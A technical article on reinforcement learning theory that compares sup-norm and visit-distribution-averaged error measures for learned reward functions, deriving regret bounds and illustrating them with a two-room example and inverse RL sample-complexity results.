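# Choosing a distance between reward functions: sup-norm error, expected error under visit distributions, and what each guarantees

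## What an error measure for a learned reward has to do

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to every step an agent can take, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. The reward is easy to write down for chess or Go, but harder for most real tasks. Even getting a robot to insert a peg from camera images usually takes a learned reward, according to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). Engineers therefore fit a reward function to data about what people want, and the fit is never exact. Comparing two fitting methods, or proving that one of them works, requires a measure of how far the learned reward is from the true one. Several such measures are in use, and they can give very different answers for the same pair of rewards.

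### Policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward R(s, a, s') may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s'.

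A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards along the way:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, which keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. An optimal policy is one with the highest return.

One of the smallest MDPs in which anything can go wrong has a start state S, two rooms H and T, and a discount factor γ = 0.9. From S, the action "left" leads to H and "right" leads to T, and the agent then stays in that room forever. The true reward is 1 for each step from H to H and 0 otherwise. Going left earns 0 on the first step and 1 on every later one, so its discounted return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Going right earns 0, so an expert who knows the true reward goes left.

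### Where learned rewards come from

One source is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so. Another is preferences: a person watches two clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Modellers commonly assume that the choice is noisy, with clear differences easier to judge than small ones. If the two clips have discounted reward totals G₁ and G₂, then

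$$P(\text{the person picks clip 2}) = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}$$

where a larger β means a more reliable judge. Training adjusts the reward until the recorded choices become likely under this formula. People can also supply ratings, a score for an episode or (in one project that Gleave and colleagues cite) a hand-drawn "sketch" of how reward accumulates over it.

Often, many reward functions fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out this ambiguity for each data source. In the two-room example, the expert never enters T. If the rest of the learned reward is correct, any value below 1 for the step from T to T leaves "left" as the only optimal choice, so demonstrations cannot distinguish those values.

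A learned reward is mainly used as the target for an optimiser, a reinforcement learning algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest return under that reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the term "proxy reward" for such a stand-in, which the agent optimises because it does not know the true reward. The advantage over copying the demonstrator is that a reward function also scores behaviour nobody has demonstrated, so the optimiser may find something better than the demonstrations. It may also find behaviour that only looks better because the learned reward is wrong about it.

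### Visit distributions

Almost every result about reward error goes through one identity, which needs one more definition. The visit distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each transition:

$$d^\pi(s,a,s') = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ s_{t+1}=s')$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1, because the weights γ^t sum to 1/(1 − γ). *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (Zhang, Tang and Lan, 2026) defines the shares in this form, and much of the literature calls them the normalised (discounted) occupancy measure. For the expert who goes left, the step from S to H happens only at time 0 and has share 0.1. The step from H to H happens at every later time and has share 0.9.

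Now write x for a transition and start from the return:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_x P_\pi(x_t = x)\,R(x) = \sum_x R(x) \sum_t \gamma^t P_\pi(x_t = x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d^\pi(x)\,R(x)$$

The first expression spells out the expected reward at each time. The second swaps the two sums, which is safe because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The third puts in the definition of the visit distribution. So

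$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^\pi}[R(x)]}{1-\gamma}$$

For the expert, the average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and dividing by 0.1 gives the 9 again. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) prove the identity line by line for rewards on states and actions in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. They also give a way to picture the visit distribution. If we stop the agent at a random time, with probability (1 − γ)γ^t of stopping at time t, and record the transition it is making, the recorded transition follows the visit distribution.

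What makes the identity so useful here is that it is linear in the reward. Subtract it for the true reward R from the same thing for a learned reward R̂, and

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^\pi}[\hat R(x) - R(x)]}{1-\gamma}$$

The error in a policy's return is the average reward error over the transitions it visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Errors on transitions that the policy never makes have no effect. Most of the disagreement over how to measure reward error is about whether to average over the visits of the expert, of the policy that the optimiser produces, or of every policy at once.

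### Regret

Regret is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. If π̂ is optimal for R̂, the regret is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)$$

Regret is hard to interpret on its own, because multiplying the true reward by a thousand also multiplies the regret by a thousand. Normalised regret divides regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable true returns, giving a number from 0 to 1. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* for dividing by this gap, because a tiny regret should count as a large loss if the gap is hardly larger than the regret.

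Real optimisers often stop short of the optimum, so the same paper uses a broader notion of regret. This is the largest loss of true return that can come from switching from one policy to another whose learned return is at least as high. Ordinary regret is the loss from one such switch.

### Norms, metrics and pseudometrics

With finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a vector with one number per transition. A norm measures the size of a vector. It is never negative, it is zero only for the zero vector, multiplying the vector by c multiplies the norm by |c|, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The norm of R̂ − R is then a distance between the two rewards.

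Such a distance is a metric. The distance from anything to itself is zero, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and going from x to y through a third point is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). A metric must also be positive between any two different things. A pseudometric drops this last requirement, and Gleave and colleagues consider it usually the better choice for rewards, because two different reward functions can be interchangeable for every practical purpose. They also describe a use for the triangle inequality. Suppose querying the true reward of a benchmark takes a lot of resources. Its builders can construct a stand-in within distance ε of the true reward, and everybody else can measure the distance to the stand-in, knowing that the distance to the true reward is at most ε larger.

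### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

A reward function is interchangeable with any positive multiple of itself, because the scaling multiplies every return by the same constant and so doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Less obviously, one can add potential shaping. Pick any bounded function Φ on states and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Along a trajectory the additions telescope:

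$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this kind of shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to speed up training with extra rewards. They also proved that any other change may make a suboptimal policy look optimal, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

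Knowing the transition probabilities is such a further assumption, and it allows one more kind of change to the reward, which Skalse and colleagues named S'-redistribution. This is any change that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. If an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either room has the same expected value as 0 for one and 2 for the other. Transitions that cannot happen may have any reward. In the two-room example, a learned reward could assign 100 to a jump from H to T without changing any return, because that jump is impossible.

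In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work by Skalse and Abate.

### Four learned rewards for the two rooms

Suppose four teams each learn a reward for the two-room environment. The table shows the four learned rewards and the true reward, along with the return for going left and for going right under each.

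| Reward | S to H | H to H | S to T | T to T | Return of left | Return of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| R1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| R2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| R3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| R4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

R1 differs slightly from the true reward in both rooms. R2 matches the true reward except on the step from T to T, where R2 is 2. R3 is ten times the true reward. R4 is the true reward after shaping with Φ(H) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, which moves the whole payoff of room H to the step that enters it.

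Only R2 makes the optimiser choose wrongly. It sends the agent right, where the true return is 0, so the regret is 9 and the normalised regret is 1, the worst possible. The other three have no regret at all. They even rank every policy correctly, including those that pick a direction at random. For R3 and R4 that is clear from how they arise. R1 looks like plain noise, but it equals 0.8 times the truth plus shaping with Φ(S) = −0.9 and Φ(H) = Φ(T) = −1. (An environment with a single real decision is forgiving in this way. With more decisions, small random errors would generally disturb the ranking somewhere.)

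### What to ask of a measure

The obvious demand is that a small value should guarantee small regret. Skalse and colleagues call a measure d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned return of π₂ is at least that of π₁,

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

The size of U matters in practice. A guarantee with U in the thousands is worth little until d is minute.

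A large value of d should also mean that a large loss is possible. Otherwise, harmless rewards such as R3 can receive large values. This property, called completeness, requires that for some pair of policies the loss is at least a fixed multiple of d, again relative to the range of true returns.

An error measure must also be practical to compute. Gleave and colleagues concede that a true reward is rarely available for comparison outside benchmarks. They suggest using a stand-in reward fitted to a large set of human data or, if that isn't possible, comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest cluster. In both cases the evaluator has a limited sample of transitions, and a measure that depends on transitions outside that sample is hard to estimate.

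Finally, the error measure's verdict should still hold when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that wrongly ranks C above B. While the agent can reach A, this mistake doesn't show in its behavior. If A is closed off, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. S'-redistribution causes a similar problem, because the previously harmless 100 starts to matter in a new building with a door from H to T.

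No measure can meet all of these demands in full. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is random regardless of what the agent does. All policies then earn the same return, and regret is zero for any learned reward. A large value of a distance that ignores the environment therefore cannot guarantee large regret in every environment. There are four main views on which demands to relax.

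The strictest measure is the L-infinity or sup-norm distance, which takes the largest absolute error over all transitions. A second averages the error under a visit distribution, often the expert's, so that errors on frequently visited transitions count more. A third kind, which includes the EPIC and STARC distances, removes differences such as scaling and shaping before comparing the rewards. The last considers only behaviour and measures the true return lost by acting optimally for the learned reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the best-response distance and places it at the weak end of its scale, with norms at the strong end.

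## The case for the largest error anywhere (L-infinity distance)

In symbols, the L-infinity distance between a learned reward R̂ and the true reward R is

$$\|\hat R - R\|_\infty = \max_{s,a,s'} |\hat R(s,a,s') - R(s,a,s')|$$

People choose the L-infinity distance because they don't know in advance which transitions the optimised policy will visit. In the two-room example, the policy that is optimal for R2 spends 90% of its discounted time on the one step where R2 is wrong. The expert never takes that step, so the average error over the expert's visits is zero.

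The average error depends on the distribution over transitions, and it is largest when all the weight is on the transition with the largest error. The L-infinity distance is therefore the largest average error under any distribution. If it is at most ε, the average error is at most ε for every policy, including policies nobody has considered.

### From reward error to regret

Suppose that R̂ differs from R by at most ε on every transition. The difference between a policy's learned and true returns is its average reward error divided by 1 − γ, and an average of numbers between −ε and ε also lies between −ε and ε. So, for every policy π,

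$$|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Now let π* be optimal for the true reward and π̂ for the learned one. Then

$$J_R(\pi^*) \;\le\; J_{\hat R}(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J_R(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first and last steps use the limit on return errors, once for each policy. The middle step uses only the fact that π̂'s learned return is at least as high as π*'s. Subtracting J_R(π̂) from both ends shows that the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

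This argument needs few assumptions, and none about the algorithm that found π̂. If the algorithm stops at a policy whose learned return is η below the maximum, the middle step adds η to the bound, and the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + η. The argument also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so switching to a policy with a higher learned return lowers the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

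The bound also doesn't depend on the start distribution or the transition probabilities. A small L-infinity distance calculated for one building therefore limits the regret in another building with the same states and actions but different doors. Researchers continue to look for guarantees that hold when the dynamics change. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) collect expert demonstrations under several different dynamics, first cycling through all of them and then choosing the ones that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove sample-complexity guarantees for transfer to any dynamics.

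The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1, because the regret bound multiplies the largest error by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. Guaranteeing a regret below 1 at γ = 0.99 therefore requires a reward accurate to 0.005 everywhere.

### The bound cannot be improved

A slightly modified two-room example attains the bound. Suppose the true reward is 0.6 for both transitions on the left (S to H and H to H) and 0.4 for both on the right, while the learned reward is 0.5 throughout. The largest error is 0.1, so at γ = 0.9 the regret can be at most 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2.

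Under the true reward, going left earns 0.6/0.1 = 6 and going right earns 4. Under the learned reward both earn 5, so an optimiser may go right, which gives a regret of 2. That is the whole gap between the best and worst policies, so the normalised regret is 1.

The example also works without a tie. If the learned reward is 0.499 on the left and 0.501 on the right, the optimiser strictly prefers the wrong room. The largest error is then 0.101, the bound is 2.02 and the regret is still 2.

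The regret in this example is so large because the learned reward is too low at every step of the better policy and too high at every step of the worse one. Errors with mixed signs would partly cancel, and the regret would usually be well below the bound. But a guarantee that uses only the size of the largest error has to cover the case where every error favors the worse policy.

### The older result for value functions

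Reinforcement learning had a bound of the same form long before work on distances between learned rewards. It concerns the optimal value function V*, where V*(s) is the best return achievable from state s. An agent with only an approximation V̂ can act greedily by choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted approximate value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994) prove in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that if V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) from any starting state. This improves a bound by Bertsekas (1987) by a factor of γ.

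Their proof considers the state where the greedy policy's loss, L, is largest. The agent's estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most γε, because only the discounted value of the next state is approximate. The greedy action must look at least as good to the agent as the optimal one, so choosing it loses at most 2γε at this step. The agent then arrives in states where the loss is again at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

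Singh and Yee extend the result in two ways. First, if the immediate rewards are also wrong by up to α, the limit on the loss becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). With exact values (ε = 0), this has the same form as the reward bound, but their agent still uses the true reward's values, while an optimiser of a learned reward computes its values from that reward. Second, they cover errors in the optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), the best return after taking action a in state s. If the estimate of Q* is wrong by up to ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

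Deriving the reward bound from the Q-function bound gives a weaker result. A reward error of ε can shift the optimal Q-function by ε/(1 − γ), and substituting that into the Q-function bound gives 2ε/(1 − γ)². In the example above, this would allow a regret of 20 instead of 2. The direct argument compares whole policies, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) appears only once.

Value functions have a practical advantage over learned rewards, because one can bound their error ε without knowing V*. Singh and Yee point out that ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest change that one further round of value updates would make. This bound relies on an equation, supplied by the environment, that the true values must satisfy. A learned reward has no equivalent check because the environment supplies no such equation for what people want.

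### Why theorists of inverse reinforcement learning use it

Demonstrations don't single out one reward function, so theorists often study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, ask how errors in the estimated environment and expert policy carry over to this set, and from there to a policy trained in a different environment. A reward r on states and actions is feasible exactly when one can write it as

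$$r(s,a) = -A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s] + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

for some non-negative function A and some function V. The first term is a penalty of any size on the actions that the expert avoids. The other two are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next state.

The learner has to estimate which actions the expert takes and the transition probabilities P. Metelli and colleagues (2021) show that for every feasible reward, the estimated set contains a reward whose error is bounded at each state-action pair. The bound has two parts, one from wrongly believing that the expert takes the action and the other from error in estimating P for that pair. Since each pair has its own bound, the largest bound is a natural summary.

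The 2021 paper's criterion for success, however, is the largest gap between optimal Q-functions in the target environment, not the L-infinity distance between rewards. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) instead measures how much value is lost, from the start state, by following the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two sets of rewards using a Hausdorff distance built on the L-infinity distance. It is the largest L-infinity distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. They use the L-infinity distance because accuracy in this sense carries over to the other criteria. In an episode of H steps, where H plays the role of 1/(1 − γ), an error of ε between rewards leads to an error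 of at most Hε in the optimal Q-functions and at most 2Hε in the performance of the resulting policy.

The table shows the sample sizes that the three papers prove sufficient. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. A generative model is a simulator that the learner can set to any state and action. The first two rows omit logarithmic factors, and the last row omits all of them except log(1/δ).

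| Paper | What must be within ε | Access to the environment | Order of the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues (2021) | Optimal Q-functions in a target environment with discount γ′ | Generative model | γ²R_max²SA / ((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²) |
| Lindner and colleagues | Value lost from the start state | Whole episodes only | H⁵R_max²SA / ε² |
| Metelli and colleagues (2023) | Largest reward difference, between sets of rewards in [−1, 1] | Generative model | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε² |

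The last row is the easiest to explain. The error of an average estimated from n samples of a state-action pair shrinks like 1/√n, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, and halving ε takes four times as many. The values being averaged can be as large as H, which contributes a factor of H². Transition probabilities that vary from step to step must be estimated separately at each of the H steps, for each of the SA state-action pairs.

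The extra S comes from the Hausdorff distance, which requires the guarantee to hold for the least favourable reward in the set. The learner therefore needs the whole distribution over S next states, not just one average.

Metelli and colleagues (2023) also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case. A very simple strategy matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every state, action and time step equally often and stops once the widest confidence interval is below ε.

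For a regret of at most ρ, the factor 2H requires ε to be ρ/(2H). Substituting this into the last row changes H³ to H⁵, the same power of the horizon as in Lindner and colleagues' result. With this approach, doubling the length of the task multiplies the data needed by 32.

Some later results cover weaker access to data. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give guarantees for both data collected in advance and online learning. Their sample sizes are nearly optimal, and they describe their metrics as stronger than those of earlier work.

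However, a small distance between sets doesn't mean the learned reward is close to the true one. In the two-room example, the exact feasible set contains one reward that assigns −1 to the step from T to T and another that assigns 0.9, so the two are 1.9 apart. With perfect data the Hausdorff distance would be zero, but the algorithm could still pick either reward. Metelli and colleagues (2023) list how the guarantee for the set relates to the one reward an algorithm selects as one of the open questions. For transfer, Metelli and colleagues (2021) assume that every reward compatible with the expert in the first environment is also compatible with optimal behaviour in the second.

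### Large distances without regret

The bound on regret is one-sided, as the four learned rewards from the two-room example show.

| Reward | L-infinity distance | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| R2 | 2 | 40 | 9 |
| R3 | 9 | 180 | 0 |
| R4 | 9 | 180 | 0 |

R3 (ten times the truth) and R4 (the truth after shaping) are harmless but are each at distance 9 from the true reward, while R2, which sends the agent into the wrong room, is at distance only 2. Ranking the four teams' rewards by L-infinity distance would therefore place the one failure second closest to the truth. The bounds of 40 and 180 are useless, since no policy in this environment can lose more than 9.

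A defender can reply that a safety certificate only has to be right when it is issued. If ε is small, the regret is small, and nothing in the table contradicts that. This is a fair answer for someone who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't help someone comparing methods. In the experiments of Skalse and colleagues, one distance built on sup norms hardly correlated with regret.

Scaling and shaping the learned reward leave its optimal policies unchanged, so the regret bound applies equally to every rescaled or reshaped version of R̂. We can therefore repair the problem by using the distance from R to the closest version. For R3 and R4 that distance is zero. Canonicalisation repairs the problem fully by mapping all interchangeable rewards to one representative before comparing them.

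### Small distances with everything lost

Scale also causes a more dangerous failure, in which the distance is small but the learned reward leads to a bad policy. Suppose the true reward is 0.01R and the learned one is −0.01R, where R is the original two-room reward. The largest error is 0.02. Going left truly earns 0.09, but under the learned reward it earns −0.09, so the optimiser goes right and earns nothing. The normalised regret is 1. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that εR and −εR rank all policies in opposite orders, unless R values them all equally, and that shrinking ε makes the distance between the two rewards as small as one likes.

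The guarantee holds here, since it allows a regret of 0.4 and the actual regret is 0.09. But it limits only absolute regret, and 0.09 is the most any policy could lose in this case. Singh and Yee gave a similar warning in 1994 about tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal. With strong discounting, a policy that never reaches the goal may lose very little return. For example, if the goal gives a reward of 1, is 20 steps away and γ = 0.5, never reaching it lowers the return by less than 0.000001.

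The usual reply is to fix the scale, but the way it is fixed matters. Metelli and colleagues (2023) restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Both limits keep rewards from being too large, but they still allow 0.01R and −0.01R. Dividing each reward function by its largest absolute value isn't enough either. If the reward is 1 everywhere plus 0.01 for staying in room H, its largest value is 1.01, but the best and worst policies differ by only 0.09.

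What does work is to divide by the range of true returns:

$$\text{normalised regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)}$$

For the original two-room reward, the range is 9, so an ε of 0.045 guarantees a normalised regret of at most 0.1. For 0.01R, the same guarantee needs an ε of 0.00045. We therefore can't judge whether an error of 0.01 per step is small without knowing the range of returns.

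Preference data may not determine that range. In the choice model from the previous section, β and the reward appear only as a product, so doubling all rewards and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The scale of the learned reward therefore depends on the value of β that the engineer assumes.

### One transition can decide the distance

A learned reward that is perfect except for a value of 100 on the impossible jump from H to T has an L-infinity distance of 100 and no regret. The distance can also greatly overstate regret when the errors are on transitions that are possible but very rare. Suppose that no policy can spend more than a thousandth of its discounted time on a particular transition, and that the learned reward is wrong by 1 there and correct elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, this error changes any policy's return by at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so the regret is at most 0.02,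 while the L-infinity bound is 20.

Lindner and colleagues use this reasoning to justify measuring lost value: errors in states that are difficult to reach hardly affect the policy's performance. Their experiments also suggest that it is wasteful to reduce uncertainty everywhere. In a simulated environment with four paths, the version of their algorithm that explores wherever any policy's value is uncertain needed about 24,000 samples to bring normalised regret below 0.4. The full version, which concentrates on policies that could still be optimal and plans its exploration further ahead, needed about 11,000. (Random exploration needed about 18,000.)

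Metelli and colleagues (2023) accept the objection for learners who can only run episodes from the start and have no simulator. Such a learner can't control the largest error if some states are almost unreachable. They suggest replacing it with the worst average error that any policy can experience:

$$\sup_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^\pi}\big[\,|\hat R(x) - R(x)|\,\big]$$

(They state it for episodes of fixed length; this is the discounted version.) The same regret proof works with this quantity in place of ε. The impossible jump now contributes 0, while the error in R2 still contributes 1.8, because the agent can spend 90% of its time on a step that is wrong by 2. The drawback is that the guarantee now depends on the transition probabilities. Only the original L-infinity distance includes the error of 100 on the jump from H to T before someone builds a door that makes the jump possible.

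### Nobody can test every transition

An environment described by 50 on-off switches has about 10¹⁵ states, too many to check one by one. A test on randomly drawn transitions can show that large errors are uncommon. If 3,000 independent draws turn up no error above ε, we can be 95% confident that such errors make up less than about a thousandth of the distribution. But the test doesn't limit how large those errors can be, and an optimiser may find a policy that repeats one of them forever. If the demonstrator is still learning the task, even unlimited data may not make the largest error small.

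Any claim about untested transitions requires an assumption about the reward function. A common one is that the reward is linear, R(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a known feature vector with Euclidean length at most 1. If the estimated weights are within Euclidean distance ε of the true weights, the reward error is at most ε on every transition, tested or not. The learner needs to estimate only one weight per feature. If the features miss part of what people care about, that part adds to the error. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) turns to linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are also linear in known features, because no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces.

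Smoothness is a weaker assumption. Suppose neither the true nor the learned reward can change by more than K per unit of distance between transitions, and every transition lies within r of a tested one. The largest error is then at most the largest tested error plus 2Kr. This works well in one or two dimensions, but in ten dimensions, a grid with ten points along each axis requires ten billion tests.

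Restricting the class of rewards can also make the L-infinity distance between feasible sets behave worse. Metelli and colleagues (2023) show this for rewards that depend only on the state. In their example, an expert chooses between two actions that lead to a room "plus" or a room "minus". The first action leads to "plus" with a probability slightly above ½, and the second leads to each room with probability ½. The expert takes the first action, so "plus" must have at least as high a reward as "minus".

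If the learner's estimate of that probability is slightly below ½, the learner concludes instead that "minus" must have at least as high a reward as "plus". If the true rewards are 1 for "plus" and −1 for "minus", the nearest reward that the learner considers possible is 0 for both rooms, at a distance of 1, however small the mistake. Without the restriction this doesn't happen, because a tiny bonus for the first action itself would explain the expert's choice. Metelli and colleagues (2023) use this example to rule out learning the restricted set efficiently by estimating the transition probabilities, but they add that state-only rewards may still be learnable in other ways.

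## The case for average error under a visit distribution

An expected distance replaces the largest error with an average. For a distribution D over transitions, the average absolute error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,|\hat R(x)-R(x)|\,\big]$$

Many people average the squared error instead. The square root of that average is at least as large as the average absolute error, so a small average squared error guarantees a small average absolute error.

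### What an average has in its favour

Reward training already minimises something like this distance. Engineers who fit a reward to ratings of individual steps usually minimise the average squared error on those steps, which is an expected distance with D set to the data distribution. Preference training similarly penalises errors in the gap G₂ − G₁ between two clips' totals, averaged over the pairs of clips in the data, because the probability of picking clip 2 in the choice model from the first section depends only on β and that gap.

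An average is also easy to estimate. To sample from a policy's visit distribution, we run the policy, stop at each transition with probability 1 − γ, and record the transition where we stop. If no error exceeds 1, about 4,600 independent draws are enough to estimate the average error to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true one. The same number of draws is enough whether there are four states or 10¹⁵. Each draw does require the true reward, or a human rating good enough to replace it.

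The average gives no weight to errors that cannot affect behaviour and little weight to errors on rarely visited transitions. A value of 100 on the impossible jump from H to T could by itself determine the L-infinity distance, but it adds nothing to the average.

The best argument for the average is the visit-distribution identity. The average signed error under a policy's visits, divided by 1 − γ, is exactly the error in the policy's learned return, whereas the L-infinity distance only bounds the size of that error. For example, R3 is ten times the true reward, which averages 0.9 under the expert's visits, so R3's average error is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 81, the difference between the expert's learned return of 90 and its true return of 9.

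Taking absolute values loses some of this precision. R4, the shaped reward, is 9 too high on the step into room H and 1 too low on every step inside it. Weighted by the expert's visits, these errors cancel (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0), so the expert's return under R4 is correct. The average absolute error is still 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Evaluators accept this loss of precision because errors that cancel for one policy may add up for another.

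Average error under a policy's visits is therefore the right measure for evaluating that one fixed policy, and the L-infinity distance is stricter than necessary. However, people learn rewards to find new policies.

### Whose visits?

Three distributions are easy to confuse here.

- **The expert's visits** are the transitions that the demonstrator makes.
- **The data distribution** covers whatever transitions engineers used to train or test the reward. With demonstrations it coincides with the expert's visits, but it need not in general. Zhao and colleagues, for example, let any "behaviour policy" collect the states, while the expert only supplies feedback about actions in them.
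- **The trained policy's visits** are those of π̂, the policy that the optimiser finds for the learned reward. Nobody can sample from them until the reward is finished and the optimiser has run.

To see what each of them can prove, suppose that the expert's policy π* is optimal, and split the regret into three parts:

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) = \big[J_R(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\hat R}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)\big]$$

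The middle part is never positive, because π̂ is optimal for the learned reward. Applying the visit-distribution identity to the other two gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\pi^*}}[R(x) - \hat R(x)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\hat\pi}}[\hat R(x) - R(x)]}{1-\gamma}$$

The trained policy can have regret only if the learned reward is too low on average along the expert's path or too high on average along the trained policy's path. A small average error under the expert's visit distribution limits the first of these errors. It guarantees that the learned reward gives an accurate estimate of the expert's return, but not of any other policy's return.

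The next table gives the average absolute error of each of the four learned rewards from the two-room example under all three distributions. For the data distribution, we assume that half of the recorded trajectories go left and half go right.

| Reward | Expert's visits | Data (half left, half right) | Trained policy's visits | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9 |
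| R3 | 8.1 | 4.05 | 8.1 | 0 |
| R4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |

R2 is the only harmful reward, but its average error under the expert's visits is zero because its only error is in room T, which the trained policy visits but the expert doesn't. The bound above is (0 + 1.8)/0.1 = 18, and the actual regret is 9.

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm would at least reject R2, because the expert isn't optimal under it. But suppose people rate each of the expert's steps and an engineer fits a reward to the ratings. No rating covers room T, so the fitted value there depends on how the model extrapolates, and a value of 2 fits the ratings as well as the true value of 0.

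Recording some trajectories that go right reveals the error. The error under any policy's visits is then at most the error on the data times the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of that policy's visit distribution to the data distribution. For the policy that goes right, the ratio is 2, and 2 × 0.9 gives the 1.8 in the table. If all the data come from the expert, this ratio is infinite.

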